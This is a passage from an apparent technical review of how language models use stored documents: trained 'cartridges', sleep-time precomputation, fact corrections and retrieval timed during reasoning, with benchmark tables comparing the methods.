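3. The program starts the cartridge from the stored results for the beginning of the text. It then adjusts them so that the model's predictions with the cartridge match its predictions with the chunk.

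For every token of the conversations, the training loss is

KL(P(next token | chunk, conversation so far) ‖ P(next token | cartridge, conversation so far))

This Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. A cartridge is trained to match the model's own predictions when it reads a short piece of text, so it has no obvious way to reason better than the model does with that text. It can still do better than a model that reads a very long text badly or cannot fit the text in its context window.

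On average, cartridges matched the quality of putting the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. In one test, Llama 8B had to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook that did not fit in its context window. The model did clearly better with a cartridge made from the whole book than with the first 130,000 tokens in context, and about as well as with a 60,000-token version that people had shortened to the relevant parts.

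Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters by self-study on the same documents, which allows a rare direct comparison between storing facts in a model's weights and storing them in cartridges. At equal size, the cartridges did better on questions about the documents. They also reduced the model's general performance less. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, the model's score on MMLU, a general exam, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of up to 0.96 gigabytes, it fell only to 54.3%. These results suggest that the weights are not inherently a better place for reasoning with new facts.

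Whether a cartridge preserves reasoning depends on the task. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, made one cartridge per document for Qwen3 8B and always loaded the right one:

| Benchmark and task | No document | Full text | Cartridge, half the size | Cartridge, a hundredth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechQA: find a stated solution | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 74.7 |
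| QuALITY: understand a story or article | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| LongHealth: answer from patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 77.3 |
| FinQA: calculate from financial reports | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 23.0 |

Compression did not lower the score when the model only had to find a fact, but it cut the score by nearly two-thirds when the model had to calculate. This drop may be due to missing numbers rather than weaker reasoning. The financial reports average only about 1,000 tokens and contain dense tables, and a cartridge a hundredth of that size has room for about ten tokens. In Chlon and Huang's terms, the loss could lie in the information stored, not in decoding. Apart from a one-point gain on TechQA, the cartridges never beat the text, but they let the model use the same document with fewer computing resources.

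Preparing a cartridge takes a lot of computation. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors to make one that worked as well as the text itself for Llama 8B. Cartridges trained separately can also interfere with each other. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, accuracy on five-choice questions fell from 73.6% to 26.0%, close to guessing. Training them with other cartridges present raised it to 77.8%.

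Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, traced about half of this kind of accuracy loss to duplicate start markers. Each cartridge begins with its own copy of the marker that opens a text, whereas a normal context has only one. With eight cartridges, accuracy fell by 26.25 points, and deleting the extra copies recovered 13.75 of them. Shepard also found that adding new documents to a cartridge without repeating the old training data was no better than never updating it.

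### Work done before the question arrives

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained cartridges on the plain text as well as on self-study's conversations, which makes self-study a good test of whether reasoning done in advance makes a fact more useful. The cartridges trained on plain text could reproduce it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but did poorly on questions that required more than reproducing it. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure with text memorised in a model's weights. A model reads cartridges through attention, so the failure to use memorised text cannot be limited to text stored in weights.

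Varying the conversations by using five kinds of instruction instead of one raised accuracy on the patient records from 43.6% to 48.4% and improved the Kalamang translations. It made no significant difference on questions about research papers. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest this is because those questions need less reasoning.

*Sleep-time Compute* (2025) proposes that a model can also do such work without training, by thinking about a document while nobody is waiting for an answer. The model rewrites the context as notes that make questions easier to answer, then uses them when a question comes. With the Hallsey notice, it might write that anyone due on the mainland early on Monday has to leave on Saturday. It could then answer the vet's question just by looking up that note.

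The method works best when the context makes the questions predictable. If it doesn't, the paper suggests that it may be better to do the computation after the question arrives. For example, a note about how a timetable affects Monday appointments doesn't help answer a question about its other effects.

In one of Parametric RAG's experiments, rewriting documents and generating question-and-answer pairs from them in advance did not help Llama 3 8B answer multi-hop questions. Su, Yan and colleagues put this generated text in the prompt to check that it was not responsible for their results. The model's F1 score fell from 33.7 with ordinary retrieval to 24.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and from 22.8 to 20.0 on HotpotQA, but rose from 16.1 to 22.6 on PopQA's single-fact questions. The model had written the questions about one document at a time, so they were unlikely to include the links between documents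 that multi-hop questions need. The longer prompt may also have hurt performance.

This limits what working out consequences in advance can explain about ingrained facts. A few notes cover only the consequences that somebody thought of, while years of web text about a real island would cover many more. The advantage of an ingrained fact may therefore depend on how ordinary the question is.

Shepard's experiments with corrections show how much it can matter whether a text spells out its relevance. The model was given an older text, or a stored reading of it, along with a correction to one fact, and then answered two-hop questions that depended on the correction. The experiments used questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from a fully corrected text and incorrectly from the old one.

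The model gave the updated answer to only about a third of these questions with a single realistic correction, and to fewer than a tenth with 512 revisions in the context. Irrelevant padding of the same length lowered accuracy much less, so the number of tokens was not the main cause of the drop. On single-hop questions, by contrast, accuracy improved as updates accumulated and then levelled off.

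The wording of an update mattered far more than where it was placed. The model used an update more than nine times out of ten when the update named the question it affected, but only one time in ten when it just gave a labelled value. These rates differed by less than a percentage point between pasting the update as text and inserting it into the stored results.

For Hallsey, the first kind of update might read, "The day on which nobody can sail to Edith Corran's birthplace is now Tuesday," and the second only, "New value: Tuesday." The first is much easier to use because it already connects the painter to the ferry.

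However, Shepard found that when the update named the question, the model accepted false values almost as often as true ones, so the high rate is not evidence of good reasoning. An update that states the conclusion removes the need for an inference, and it also lets whoever writes the update control the answer.

### Searching in the middle of a thought

Another approach leaves the documents as they are and trains the model to decide when to search for them as it reasons. Search-R1 does this with reinforcement learning. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares Search-R1 with the paper's own system, REALM-Retrieve, which leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a small separate network to decide when to search.

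REALM-Retrieve divides the reasoning trace into steps of about 127 tokens and gives each step an uncertainty score:

score = 0.40 · U₁ + 0.35 · U₂ + 0.25 · U₃

U₁ is the model's stated uncertainty when prompted. U₂ is higher when the names in the step are ambiguous or poorly covered in the document collection. U₃ is higher when three alternative continuations of the reasoning disagree. The small network takes the score as input, along with the question, the reasoning so far and any earlier searches. If the network triggers a search, the system adds the results at the end of the step and the model continues.

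The network learns from a reward that sets accuracy against cost:

reward = F1 − λ₁ · (number of searches) − λ₂ · (time spent searching)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the price of a search and of a delay. One question asked who directed the film that won Best Picture in the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalled the year 1989 and the film *Driving Miss Daisy* from its weights. It searched only to check the film and find the director, so its answer combined learned and retrieved facts.

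These are the results on MuSiQue for a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1:

| When the system searches | Searches per question | F1 | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 48.7 | 8,432 |
| Once, before reasoning | 1.0 | 59.4 | 9,156 |
| After every sentence | 3.4 | 65.4 | 11,284 |
| When Search-R1 decides | 2.4 | 66.8 | 10,102 |
| When REALM-Retrieve decides | 1.8 | 71.2 | 9,489 |

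The reasoning traces were longer with documents than without them, the opposite of what Do and colleagues found. A model that only repeated what it retrieved would probably not have written more. REALM-Retrieve also added less than two seconds to the 12.4 seconds the model took without search.

Timing seems to matter a great deal. When the system searched just as often but at random moments, the score fell from 71.2 to 62.7. Guo and colleagues report that documents did harm when they arrived while the model was still exploring strategies, or when they contradicted reasoning that was already sound. A similar result would follow from Ying and colleagues' idea of failed mode switching.

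But changing when a model searches also changes the query, and therefore the documents it finds. On HotpotQA, the top five results contained 81.3% of the supporting facts with REALM-Retrieve, 74.1% with Search-R1 and 68.4% with a single search at the start. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving the model more of the facts it needs, rather than from better reasoning with the same facts.

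Yu and colleagues found that models use documents better when they come before the reasoning than when the same documents come after it. A search in the middle of a reasoning trace probably helps even though its results arrive late, because by then the model has worked out what to search for.
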